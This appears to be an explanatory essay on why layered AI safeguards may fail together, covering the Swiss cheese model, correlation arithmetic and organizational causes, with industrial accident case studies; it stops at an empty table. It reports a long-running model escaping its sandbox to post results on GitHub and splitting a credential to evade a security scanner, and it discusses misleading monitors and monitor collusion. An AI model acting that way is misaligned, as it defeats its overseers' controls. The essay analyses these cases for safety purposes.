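# Common-cause organizational failure across layered AI safeguards

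## Layered safeguards and what it means for them to fail together

No single method reliably keeps a large AI system from causing harm, so the companies that build such systems use several imperfect safeguards at once. Engineers call this approach defense in depth, and its purpose is to ensure that harm occurs only if all the safeguards fail. The term comes from military strategy, and designers of nuclear reactors, chemical plants and aircraft used the approach long before AI developers did. A safeguard, or layer, is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm.

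How much protection layered safeguards give depends partly on how often each layer fails and partly on how often the layers fail together. The second rate is much harder to determine. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a study of methods for making AI systems safe, Dung and Mai (2025) knew of no earlier work dedicated to which of these methods share weaknesses.

### The layers at an AI developer

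A developer's first layer is training, and the most common way to shape a model's behavior at this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those judgments, then trains the first model to give answers that score well. If the raters consistently reward harmless behavior, harmless answers become more likely. The method depends on raters who can recognize a good answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, optimizing too much for human approval can make a model flatter or deceive its users.

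Developers run evaluations before or after release to test what a model can do or tends to do. For example, they may test whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon.

Deployment checks apply once people outside the development team can use the model. They include the decision to release it and content filters, which screen users' requests and the model's answers and block the harmful ones. Filters work well against accidental harm and much misuse, but some attacks get past them. Monitoring is also a deployment check, though it continues for as long as the model is in service and many people count it as a separate layer. For instance, a developer may watch each account's requests for signs of malicious use and close the accounts that show them.

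Incident response is what the developer does after something goes wrong. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises businesses to rehearse it in practical detail, including who leads and who sits on the response team. A developer might, for example, have a standing rule that names the person who may withdraw a model from service in the middle of the night.

### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of layered protection comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model and its critics, describes how he developed it over about ten years with direct influence from John Wreathall. The best-known version appeared in the *British Medical Journal* in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), which contrasts two ways of explaining accidents. The person approach is to blame the nurse or pilot who slipped, while the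 system approach is to assume that people make mistakes and investigate why the defenses did not hold.

Some of those defenses are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others depend on people or procedures. Reason wrote that in practice they have gaps, like slices of Swiss cheese, except that the holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices momentarily line up and a hazard passes through all of them.

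Reason gave two explanations for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders, procedure writers or senior managers create through earlier decisions, and they can go unnoticed for years before they contribute to an accident. Some, such as time pressure, understaffing and fatigue, make mistakes more likely. Others, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, leave lasting holes in the defenses. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many people swat, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

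*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes in the slices as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they happen to align. Latent conditions fit this reading poorly, because one management decision can open holes in several slices.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) makes the same point in its glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model*, using the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Hospitals guard against this by marking the side on X-rays, having the surgeon sign the correct site when first meeting the patient, and checking the record and the mark again in the operating room. In an emergency, all three safeguards can fail at once. A hurried technologist mislabels the film. The surgeon first meets the patient in the operating room, and nobody signs the site because the patient is unconscious. AHRQ considers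 such combined failures distressingly common in health care, to the point where a single safeguard may be all that protects a patient from serious harm.

### The arithmetic of independence

The case for layering has a simple mathematical form. Suppose there are $n$ safeguards, and safeguard $i$ misses a dangerous event with probability $m_i$. If the safeguards fail independently, the probability that all of them miss it is the product

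$$m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n.$$

If their failures are independent, two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will jointly miss 1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this multiplication as the claim behind all layering and says practitioners seldom work it out: "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Safeguards fail independently when knowing that one failed does not change the chance that another did. When two safeguards are not independent, the chance that both fail is the first's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed. Suppose each of two safeguards misses 10% of all attacks, but the second misses 60% of the attacks that beat the first. Together they miss 6%, six times the 1% expected if they were independent. Dependence can also help if engineers build the second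 safeguard specifically to catch what the first lets through, in which case the pair may miss less than 1%. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks could therefore both miss anywhere from none to 10% of them.

Dung and Mai compare a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The single safeguard leaves a 1% chance of harm. With the ten, harm occurs only if all of them fail. If their failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that they all fail together, the chance of harm is 10%, which is a billion times higher even though each safeguard is equally reliable in both cases.

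Real systems fall somewhere between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protective barriers that draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, treats the case of two barriers. Let $q_{cc}$ be the probability that some common cause defeats both when they are needed, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be their separate failure probabilities when no such cause is at work. The chance that both fail is then

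$$q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\, q_1 q_2.$$

When $q_1$ and $q_2$ are small, their product is tiny, and even a modest $q_{cc}$ accounts for nearly all of the total. If ten safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, and a shared cause defeats all ten once in every thousand occasions, the chance of joint failure is about one in a thousand, ten million times what it would be without the shared cause. Adding an eleventh safeguard vulnerable to the same cause, or reducing the ten's independent failure rates, would barely lower that chance.

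A different formula appears in *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal to protect government chatbots with seven layers. It begins with the product rule and then drops the assumption behind it, because three of the layers depend on interpreting the meaning of a text and an attack that fools one may fool the others. The adjustment uses a correlation factor $\rho$ that runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (completely correlated):

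$$P_{\text{correlated}} = P_{\text{independent}}^{\,1-\rho} \times P_{\text{worst layer}}^{\,\rho}.$$

This is a rule of thumb for moving between the two extremes. The values it gives for the ten safeguards are below, alongside those from the common-cause calculation.

| Assumption about ten safeguards that each fail about 10% of the time | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 10 billion |
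| Correlation factor of 0.5 | about 1 in 300,000 |
| A shared cause defeats all ten once in 1,000 occasions | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Correlation factor of 0.9 | about 1 in 80 |
| Perfectly correlated failures | 1 in 10 |

None of these figures was measured. *CivicShield* argues that the correlation should be low because the seven layers come from five distinct fields, among them cryptography, aviation safety and computational biology. That is a reason to expect little overlap, but measuring it would require counting joint failures. Engineers in other industries do count them, and often report the result as a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners.

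The example also assumes that each safeguard alone would be enough to prevent harm, which is true of few layers at an AI developer. An evaluation can prevent harm only if somebody acts on its result, and incident response usually limits harm that has already begun.

### Three ways for failures to be linked

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more safeguards because of one shared cause. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) requires that the failures result *directly* from a single event or root cause, and the International Atomic Energy Agency likewise defines such events by their "shared root causes". In a car, a voltage surge might destroy several electronic parts that all fall short of the same specification. Something similar could happen at an AI developer that used one collection of harmful requests to train both the model to refuse and the content filter. A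 request in a style missing from the collection might get past both, without either failure causing the other.

In a cascade, the failure of one safeguard causes the failure of the next. Many AI developers have published safety frameworks with conditional commitments that make this possible. If tests show that a model could help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. If the test misses the capability, the developer has no reason to add the other protections, so a single mistaken evaluation removes several layers. Multiplying the failure rates of the four measures would wrongly treat this one error as four independent errors.

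A single decision can also switch off several layers. Reason's example is Chernobyl, where the operators violated plant procedures and disabled successive safety systems before the reactor exploded. An AI developer might similarly turn off a model's filters and monitoring for an internal test and leave them off when the test grows.

ISO distinguishes cascades from common-cause failures, although it notes that a cascade can be the root of a common-cause failure. A decision to disable several systems would fit its definition of a common cause, since one event causes all the losses. Such a decision deserves separate treatment because the remedy differs. Engineers protect against common causes through diversity, building redundant safeguards differently so that they do not fail for the same reason. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* mentions barriers that measure different physical quantities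 or draw on different power sources. Diversity does not protect against a manager with the authority to turn off every barrier, but limiting that authority helps. Cascades call for later layers that operate regardless of what the earlier ones found.

### Causes that lie in the organization

The shared cause can lie in how the organization works, not only in a faulty part or a gap in a dataset. An organizational cause can affect layers that share no technical components.

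A rushed schedule is the clearest example of a common cause. Suppose a company brings a model's release forward by three weeks. The evaluation team runs fewer tests, the engineers tune the filter on fewer examples, and nobody rehearses the incident plan. The same decision has left every layer weaker than its designers intended. In Reason's terms, the new date is a latent condition, which does no harm by itself and may go unnoticed until something tests the defenses.

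Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats risk when safety competes with other goals. Where it is weak, an engineer who expects trouble for delaying a launch keeps quiet about a doubtful test result, and a colleague keeps quiet about a gap in the monitoring. Reason held that the complete absence of a reporting culture in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster. Culture can also strengthen many layers at once. He pointed to air traffic control centers and nuclear aircraft carriers, whose staff expect errors and continually rehearse for them.

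A shared blind spot is a danger that several safeguards miss because their designers made the same assumption. If everyone at a developer thinks of misuse as one harmful request in one message, the trainers teach the model to refuse such messages, the evaluators test it on them, and the engineers build the filter to detect them. A user who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps then gets past every layer, and researchers have shown that this technique works against current safeguards. More time would not necessarily help, since an unhurried team can make the same assumption.

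Developers seldom publish a figure for the combined protection of their safeguards, and their safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no numerical risk thresholds. Any assumption of independence is therefore more likely to be part of a judgment that the safeguards are sufficient together than part of a calculation that others can check. Such estimates, stated or implied, may assume more independence than exists. Some dependence is almost certain, but that alone does not make layering a poor strategy. In the example where a shared cause defeats all ten safeguards once in a thousand occasions, the stack still fails about a hundred times less often than any one safeguard alone. The dispute is over how much of the failure risk is shared at real AI developers, and how much of that shared risk comes from the organization.

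## The case for stacking imperfect safeguards

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the *International AI Safety Report* all recommend defense in depth. The report described it as a strategy that developers were already adopting (Bengio, 2025). The case for it starts from the premise that every safeguard is unreliable.

### No safeguard is reliable alone

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it doubts that any single intervention will be "the solution" and borrows its layered approach from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles.

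In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One of their two main worries is a misaligned model, which knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Their first line of defense is to train the model well, with the help of what they call amplified oversight. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers that a human judge would have missed alone. The second line assumes that the training failed, so the developer treats the model like an untrusted employee, limits what it can access, and logs and monitors what it does. Shah and colleagues think the first line could be enough in principle, but "in practice there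 will remain some holes".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists a weakness for every main technical safeguard it reviews. Developers use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to resist, but they can only train against attacks they have examples of. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from the public. Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead the monitor. Human reviewers tend to trust AI systems more than they should. Developers' own figures show that prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads, succeeded less often against newer models between May 2024 and August 2025, but the success rate within ten attempts was still relatively high.

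A system can also look sound for a long time before anyone finds its flaw. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of KataGo, a Go program that played far better than people until researchers discovered a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

Some researchers hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, would be the exception, since it should be harder for a deceptive model to disguise those computations than its answers. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability and is one of Shah's co-authors, no longer expects this. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that no single approach will guarantee that AI systems do what their developers intend, and that the only choice is to layer safeguards like slices of Swiss cheese, which would make interpretability one of several layers.

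### What an imperfect layer adds

The calculation for two overlapping safeguards extends to any number of them. Suppose the first misses a share $m_1$ of dangerous events. Let $c_2$ be the share of those missed events that the second also misses, $c_3$ the share of the remainder that the third misses, and so on. The share that gets past all $n$ safeguards is exactly

$$m_1 \times c_2 \times c_3 \times \dots \times c_n.$$

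Each $c$ already accounts for overlap with earlier layers, so the formula does not assume independence. A new layer reduces the risk if its $c$ is below 1, meaning that it catches at least some of the events the other layers miss.

If the first of five safeguards misses 10% of events and each later one misses 60% of the events that reach it, the five together miss about 1.3%. That is nearly eight times better than the first safeguard alone. Five independent safeguards that each missed 10% would together miss only one event in 100,000, which is about 1,300 times better still. Even 1.3% may be optimistic, because the events that get past four layers are probably the hardest to catch, and the fifth may miss more than 60% of them.

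This is enough to justify adding a cheap, unreliable monitor, as long as some of its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. But it assumes that the new layer doesn't weaken the old ones, which critics of redundancy dispute.

Bengio and colleagues use infectious disease as their example. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they substantially reduce the risk of infection. They work in different ways, so a virus that gets past the vaccine is no better at surviving soap. The three could still fail from a common cause, since a person who distrusts health officials may skip them all.

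Some useful layers are outside the developer's organization. Anyone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials as well as instructions, so controls on laboratory reagents and screening of synthetic DNA orders can still protect people after every safeguard on the model has failed. A rushed release at an AI company doesn't weaken a DNA supplier's screening. Shah and colleagues also propose using AI to find and patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues expect defense in depth to help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and less with systemic risks such as labor market disruption.

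Diminishing returns are another argument for layers. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, notes that adding to a single defense usually helps less and less, so the thousandth nuclear warhead adds far less deterrence than the tenth. Similarly, a developer that has already spent heavily on training its model to refuse harmful requests may gain more from its first decent monitor than from more training.

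### Warnings and time

A layer can be useful even if it stops nothing. OscarD gives the example of military outposts. An invading army will probably overrun them, but they delay it and give the main defenses useful information. Similarly, a user who keeps triggering an AI developer's safety monitors reveals something about their intentions, and Shah and colleagues suggest restricting that user's access.

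OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited, monitored internal use of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Evaluations had not revealed how persistently the model would pursue a task. In one test, it was told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

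The evaluations and the sandbox both failed, but OpenAI had time to repair them because it was watching a small deployment. This supports the argument for layers, although the account is OpenAI's own and doesn't report how much each version of the safeguards caught. The incident also shows which failures leave time for repair. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it. The leaked material was a faster way to train a small language model. If it had been a method for making a pathogen, closing the page would have come too late. Shah and colleagues accept this limit. They favor observing and then fixing problems for most risks, but think severe harms require precautions before there is clear evidence of danger.

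### Who assumes that the layers are independent

Advocates of layering could estimate how much the layers' failures overlap, assume the overlap away or leave it open. Their wording varies.

| Source | Wording or method | Position on independence | Figure attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | "layers of independent safeguards" | Part of the definition | None |
| OpenAI | "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur" | Not mentioned | None |
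| Shah and colleagues | Separate testers reduce "shared blind spots" | Treated as something to work for | None |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Layers "compensate for each other's individual weaknesses" | Not mentioned | None |
| Dung and Mai | Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time | Compared with perfect correlation | One in ten billion, or 10% |
| *CivicShield* | Product of seven layers' failure rates, then a correction | Assumed first, then relaxed | Yes |

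The official reports come closest to assuming independence. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition, recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", and *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and its 2026 edition use nearly the same phrase. None of these passages includes a probability. The stated benefit is that if one layer fails, others can still prevent harm, which requires only that the layers don't always fail together. "Independent" may therefore mean only "separate" here, but an engineer could easily take it to mean statistically independent and multiply the layers' failure probabilities.

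OpenAI's sentence is true however strongly the failures are correlated, because it describes only what an incident requires, not how often one occurs. The company adds that stacking will "reduce the odds" of a failure but doesn't say by how much.

Shah and colleagues pay the most attention to dependence. They want the people who attack the safeguards to be separate from the people who build them. They also warn against training a model on its monitor's verdicts, since the model might learn to hide its bad behavior instead of dropping it. They write that any argument relying on AI monitors must allow for collusion, in which a misaligned monitor deliberately fails to report what it detects. Yet their plan uses amplified oversight both to train the model and to supply the most capable monitors, so a systematic flaw in that method would weaken both lines of defense.

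Hendrycks and colleagues mention correlated failures as a reason to take apparently harmless errors seriously. They also count safety culture as one of the layers, alongside technical defenses, whereas others see it as a cause behind all the layers.

These are mostly statements of principle. A calculation would more naturally belong in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Regulators of aviation and medical devices require such arguments and set the maximum risk allowed. Shah and colleagues outline a safety case that would rest on red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. They write that current tests can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Anyone trying to multiply the failure rates of a developer's safeguards would therefore struggle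 to find credible rates, and would find it even harder to learn how often the safeguards fail together.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind argue only that stacking safeguards reduces risk somewhat, which does not require the safeguards to fail independently. Their argument gives little reason for confidence that the reduction is large, and a small reduction may not be enough for catastrophic harms.

### An adversary who looks for the holes

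The Swiss cheese model suits hazards that don't seek out weaknesses, such as a hurried X-ray technologist's mistakes. OscarD argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and target the weakest point of each, so that beyond some level of skill, extra weak layers take very little effort to defeat. No amount of consumer antivirus software and firewalls would stop a state's hackers, and one highly secure layer would do better. In a reply, Chris Leong compared such a stack to six children lined up in front of a tank.

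Suppose two safeguards fail independently and each misses 10% of attacks. A random attack beats both 1% of the time, so an attacker who makes 100 varied attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker can also tell which layer blocked an attempt, and can beat the layers one at a time while keeping whatever worked, success takes about ten tries per layer, or 20 in all. Ten such layers would take about 100 tries, although a random attack would beat all ten only once in ten billion. Against this attacker, each extra layer adds about ten tries instead of multiplying the number needed by ten, even though the layers fail independently.

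The adversary may be the model itself. In another episode at OpenAI, a scanner blocked the long-running model because its command contained a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the command ran. It said openly that it did this to get around the scanner.

Another reader of OscarD's essay, zeshen, objected that safety engineers have never used layering as an excuse for weak barriers. They add a second barrier because even an excellent first one might fail. OscarD answered that limited budgets force a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. That is a fair point where a strong layer is available, but AI developers do not have one. OscarD would prefer a single strong, easily checked argument that a superintelligent system is safe, but concedes that such arguments are hard to find and might contain an unnoticed flaw.

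Developers can also make probing harder. If the attacker in the example loses access after five blocked attempts, the chance of success falls from 63% to about 5%. Hiding which layer blocked a request keeps attackers from using that information to defeat the layers one by one. Attackers can open new accounts, so these measures work best when only vetted users can reach the dangerous capabilities. Shah and colleagues also recommend giving red teams an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a loosened version of them, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than a tester.

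The more ambitious reply is that gradual progress leaves time to repair the layers. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, each generation of attackers, human or AI, will be only somewhat more capable than the last. Developers can test their safeguards as capabilities improve, and the safeguards only have to withstand the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale. OpenAI takes a similar view. It used to think of AGI as a single moment of transformation, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, each of which offers lessons for making the next one safe.

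Continuity of this kind does not guarantee much time to respond, because the assumption relates capabilities to inputs and puts no limit on how fast the inputs can grow. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will automate research and set off a runaway feedback loop, which would leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react. They suggest that AI systems may have to take over more of the safety work, so that repairs speed up too. Nobody has shown that repairs would keep pace, and AI systems doing the repairs might share the weaknesses of the model whose safeguards they are fixing.

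Someone also has to notice the hole and accept the delay while engineers close it. OpenAI did both with its long-running model when only a limited group inside the company was using it. The pause would have been harder to order if paying customers had depended on the model.

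## The case that one organization stands behind every layer

An AI developer may have one team that trains the model, another that tests it and a third that builds the filters and monitors. The teams can use quite different methods, but the same executives set their deadlines and budgets and decide which results are good enough.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson uses an offshore oil platform to show how one budget can link several failures. A builder whose budget leads him to use inferior materials in the foundation may also use them in the steel frame and the deck, and a single wave could then break all three. A risk analyst may still treat these failures as unconnected, and an engineer who studied only the drawings would not find the connection.

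If an AI developer's safeguards are linked in the same way, the developer might reduce risk more by improving the organization than by adding another safeguard.

### Latent conditions begin with senior managers

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), the creator of the Swiss cheese model drew an organization as five planes, one behind another: senior decision-makers, line managers, working conditions, the work itself, and the defenses. He assumed that latent failures, which he later called latent conditions, begin mainly as mistaken decisions by senior executives and take different forms in different departments. More senior people have more opportunity to create them.

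Reason called a general weakness a type and its particular effects tokens. Poor training, for example, is a type that can leave workers overloaded, short of time or unaware of the hazards. Each of those conditions can lead to many different unsafe acts, most of them unforeseeable. Preventing a repeat of one unsafe act removes only one token, but fixing the training may remove a whole class of them. In these terms, an organizational common cause is a type whose tokens appear in several defenses at once, so Reason's theory already allows for it.

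Reason supported the theory with an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984, in which the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had identified 387 root causes. He calculated that operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the others came from maintenance or from decisions by managers. These figures support his claim about where failures start, but they don't measure how many defenses each cause weakened.

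### Schedule pressure

AI developers do much of their safeguard work in sequence, so when the release date is fixed, delays cut most into the time for the last steps. Suppose training takes two weeks longer than planned and the date does not move. The training team drops its last round of adversarial training, then changes the model after testing has begun. The evaluators have now tested a different version from the one the company is about to release.

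The evaluators also have less time, which biases their results toward underestimating the model. To find out what a model can do, they try many prompts, give it tools and sometimes train it further. If they stop early, they may mistake their own lack of effort for a lack of dangerous capability. The engineers who build the filter then work from the attacks the evaluators found, so if the evaluators find fewer attacks, the filter blocks fewer. A strict filter also needs careful tuning to avoid blocking innocent requests, and an engineer with no time for that may loosen it instead. The overrun in training has weakened every safeguard after it, although nobody decided to lower a standard.

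The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 because it had sailed with its bow doors open. The assistant boatswain was responsible for closing them, and the first officer for checking that they were closed. Leveson notes that the first officer left the car deck before the doors were closed because he wanted to stay on schedule. Reason adds that the crew was overworked and too small, and that managers were pressing it to meet a strict timetable for docking at Dover. The first officer was therefore working under the same timetable as the rest of the crew, including the man whose work he was meant to check.

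Reason argues that production tends to take priority over safety because the rewards of production are more certain. A manager who spends money on production soon sees whether it worked, while one who spends it on safety sees, at best, that no accident happened, which could also have been luck. Likewise, an AI executive who delays a launch for more testing knows exactly how long the delay lasted, and if the tests find nothing, it looks like a waste.

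### Weak safety culture

Safety culture is harder to trace than a deadline because it can decline without any single decision. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the loss of the space shuttle. In what she called the normalization of deviance, people gradually come to regard a departure from the original standard as normal.

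The joints in the shuttle's booster rockets were sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first. Under the design, hot gas should never have damaged either ring. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they studied it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. They found more damage after later flights, but each safe return made it easier to approve the next launch. They were confident partly because of the backup ring. On a very cold morning in January 1986, both rings failed in one joint and seven astronauts died. Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that their own procedures had gradually led them to treat a warning as an expected result.

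Something similar could happen at an AI developer whose model deceives users more often than the company's standard allows. The training team cannot fix the problem in time, and the company releases the model because the filter catches most cases. No scandal follows. For the next model, the team aims to do no worse than the last one instead of meeting the original standard. The evaluators learn that a result just over the limit leads to discussion rather than delay, and they begin to explain such results as quirks of the test. The staff who watch the monitor receive hundreds of alerts about behavior that everyone now considers normal, so they raise the threshold for an alarm. Each team has relaxed its standards partly because it trusts the other two.

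Layering makes this harder to notice. Reason warned that defense in depth makes a system opaque to the people who control it. When one safeguard decays, the others usually still prevent harm, so nothing visible happens. He also described managers who respond to bad safety news by listing their safety devices. At an AI developer, that would mean answering doubts about the evaluations by pointing to the monitoring.

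In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson counts flaws in safety culture among the factors that major accidents share, and argues that an organization's leaders do the most to set that culture. If she is right, the teams responsible for different safeguards cannot easily maintain different safety cultures, because they answer to the same leaders.

### Shared blind spots

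On the night the *Titanic* sank, the ship was going too fast, the watch was poor, there were too few lifeboats and the crew had held no lifeboat drill. Each failure weakened a different protection against a collision or its consequences. Leveson suggests that the failures probably had a common source in the belief that the ship was unsinkable. People who believe this have little reason to slow down or to practice leaving the ship.

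An AI developer's staff might all assume that danger begins at public release. The training team would then teach the model to refuse harmful requests from the public, but give little thought to how it behaves when an employee assigns it a long task with access to the company's own systems. The evaluators would test it in the final weeks before launch, after employees had been using it for months, and the engineers would turn on the filters and account monitoring on launch day. During those months, the company would nominally have three safeguards but hardly any protection against a model that damages its internal systems or leaks its secrets. OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox during internal use, which shows that harm can begin before release, though OpenAI was monitoring that model.

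An ordinary audit might find nothing wrong, because people can tell an auditor which tests they skipped but not which tests never occurred to them.

### Shared staff, infrastructure and decision-makers

A US Air Force system had a relief valve that the operator could open if the pressure rose too high, and a second valve in case the first failed. Leveson describes how an operator pressed the button for the first valve and saw its indicator lights come on, but the valve had not opened. Its designers had wired the lights to show only that power had reached it. Believing the first valve was open, the operator left the second one shut, and the system exploded. The risk assessment was right that the two valves were unlikely to fail at the same time, but it did not account for the wiring of the lights, which the use of both valves depended on.

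AI developers can create the same kind of dependence when they try to save money. A company might hire one contracting firm to rate answers during training, grade answers in evaluations and label examples for the content filter. If the firm misunderstands the company's policy on, say, medical advice, the model learns the mistake, the graders mark it as correct and the filter lets it through.

The company may also have only two or three specialists in a subject such as biological weapons. They help choose the training data, write the tests and advise on the filter, so if they leave, all three safeguards weaken. A single logging service may store the evaluation records, send data to the monitors and provide the evidence for incident response. If it silently loses data about an attack, the monitors miss the attack and the response team cannot reconstruct it.

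The decision to release a model is supposed to be a check on all the earlier work. But the executive who makes it often sees only summaries from subordinates, and may also be responsible for revenue. An executive who has already promised customers a release date will tend to read ambiguous results from training, evaluations and filter tests in the same hopeful way.

### What a bad state does to the arithmetic

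These causes tend to occur together. A company short of time relies more on the same few specialists, grants more exceptions, and gives its staff little chance to question their assumptions. A simple model can therefore treat the organization as being in either a good state or a bad one. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the organization is in the bad state 10% of the time. It has three safeguards, each of which fails 5% of the time in the good state and 60% of the time in the bad state. Within either state, they fail independently. The overall failure rate of each safeguard is then

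$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.105,$$

or 10.5%. Someone who knew only this rate and assumed independence would expect all three to fail together $0.105^3$ of the time, which is about 0.12%. The true figure is

$$0.9 \times 0.05^3 + 0.1 \times 0.60^3 \approx 0.0217,$$

or about 2.2%, roughly 19 times higher. More than 99% of these joint failures happen in the bad state.

The model also fits the formula for overlapping safeguards in the case for stacking. The first safeguard misses 10.5% of dangerous events, the second misses 36% of the events that get past the first, and the third misses 57% of those that get past both. The miss rate rises because each failure is evidence that the organization is in the bad state, even though no safeguard causes another to fail. After two failures, the probability of the bad state has risen from 10% to 94%.

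| Change to the model | Chance that every safeguard fails | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17% | – |
| Halve each safeguard's failure rate in the good state | 2.16% | Less than 1% |
| Add a fourth safeguard like the others | 1.30% | 40% |
| Halve the chance of the bad state | 1.09% | 50% |
| Add a fourth safeguard that fails 10.5% of the time in either state | 0.23% | 90% |

A fourth safeguard cuts the risk by only 40%, compared with about 90% if the safeguards were independent. The reduction is smaller because nearly all the remaining risk is in the bad state, where the fourth safeguard usually fails too. Getting the full 90% would require a safeguard that the organization's problems do not affect, which may be hard to find.

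In the second row, a developer that measured its safeguards only when things were going well would find that each failed 5% of the time, and might calculate a joint failure rate of one in 8,000. The true rate is about one in 46. Engineers could halve the 5% failure rate and barely change the risk.

The result depends on how much the bad state raises each safeguard's failure rate. If each safeguard failed 20% of the time in the bad state instead of 60%, all three would fail together about 0.09% of the time, about three times the rate expected if they were independent. Even with the original numbers, three safeguards fail together about a fifth as often as a single safeguard fails, so the model doesn't undermine the case for having several. It also doesn't show that improving the organization is a better use of effort than adding safeguards, because a fourth monitor might take a month to build,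 while nobody knows how much work it would take to halve the chance of a bad state. Critics of the independence assumption often cite Bhopal as evidence that organizations do get into states this bad.

### Bhopal

Union Carbide, an American chemical company, owned 50.9% of an Indian company that made pesticides in Bhopal. One of the ingredients was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a very toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 41 tonnes of MIC. The tank overheated, a safety valve opened, and gas drifted over the city. Broughton's *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (2005) gives an estimate of 3,800 immediate deaths, and cites other estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades.

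The plant had been in decline for years. Leveson describes how demand for MIC fell sharply after 1981 and Union Carbide pressed the Indian managers to reduce losses without telling them how. The managers halved the operating and maintenance staff and stopped replacing workers who missed a shift. By 1982 Union Carbide had given up direct supervision of safety at the plant, though it kept general financial and technical control. According to Broughton, local managers were ordered in July 1984 to close the plant and prepare it for sale. When no buyer appeared, the company planned to dismantle parts of it and ship them abroad. JPT, a journal for petroleum engineers, reports that the plant was on its last production run when the accident happened. At the criminal trial, defense lawyers argued that prosecutors had proved neither the losses nor a plan to move the plant.

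Union Carbide's own investigators found that staff had shut down or disconnected several protections in the months before the leak. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), which summarizes their report for chemical engineers, lists these changes by date. It dates the shutdown of the gas scrubber to 23 October, almost six weeks before the leak, whereas Broughton puts it three weeks before. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) attributes the loss of the flare tower to corroded pipe. *The Crime of Union Carbide 07*, a page on a campaign site, quotes the Indian company's statement that the standby tank already contained some MIC.

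| Protection | Condition on the night | Decision or assumption behind it | Main account |
|---|---|---|---|
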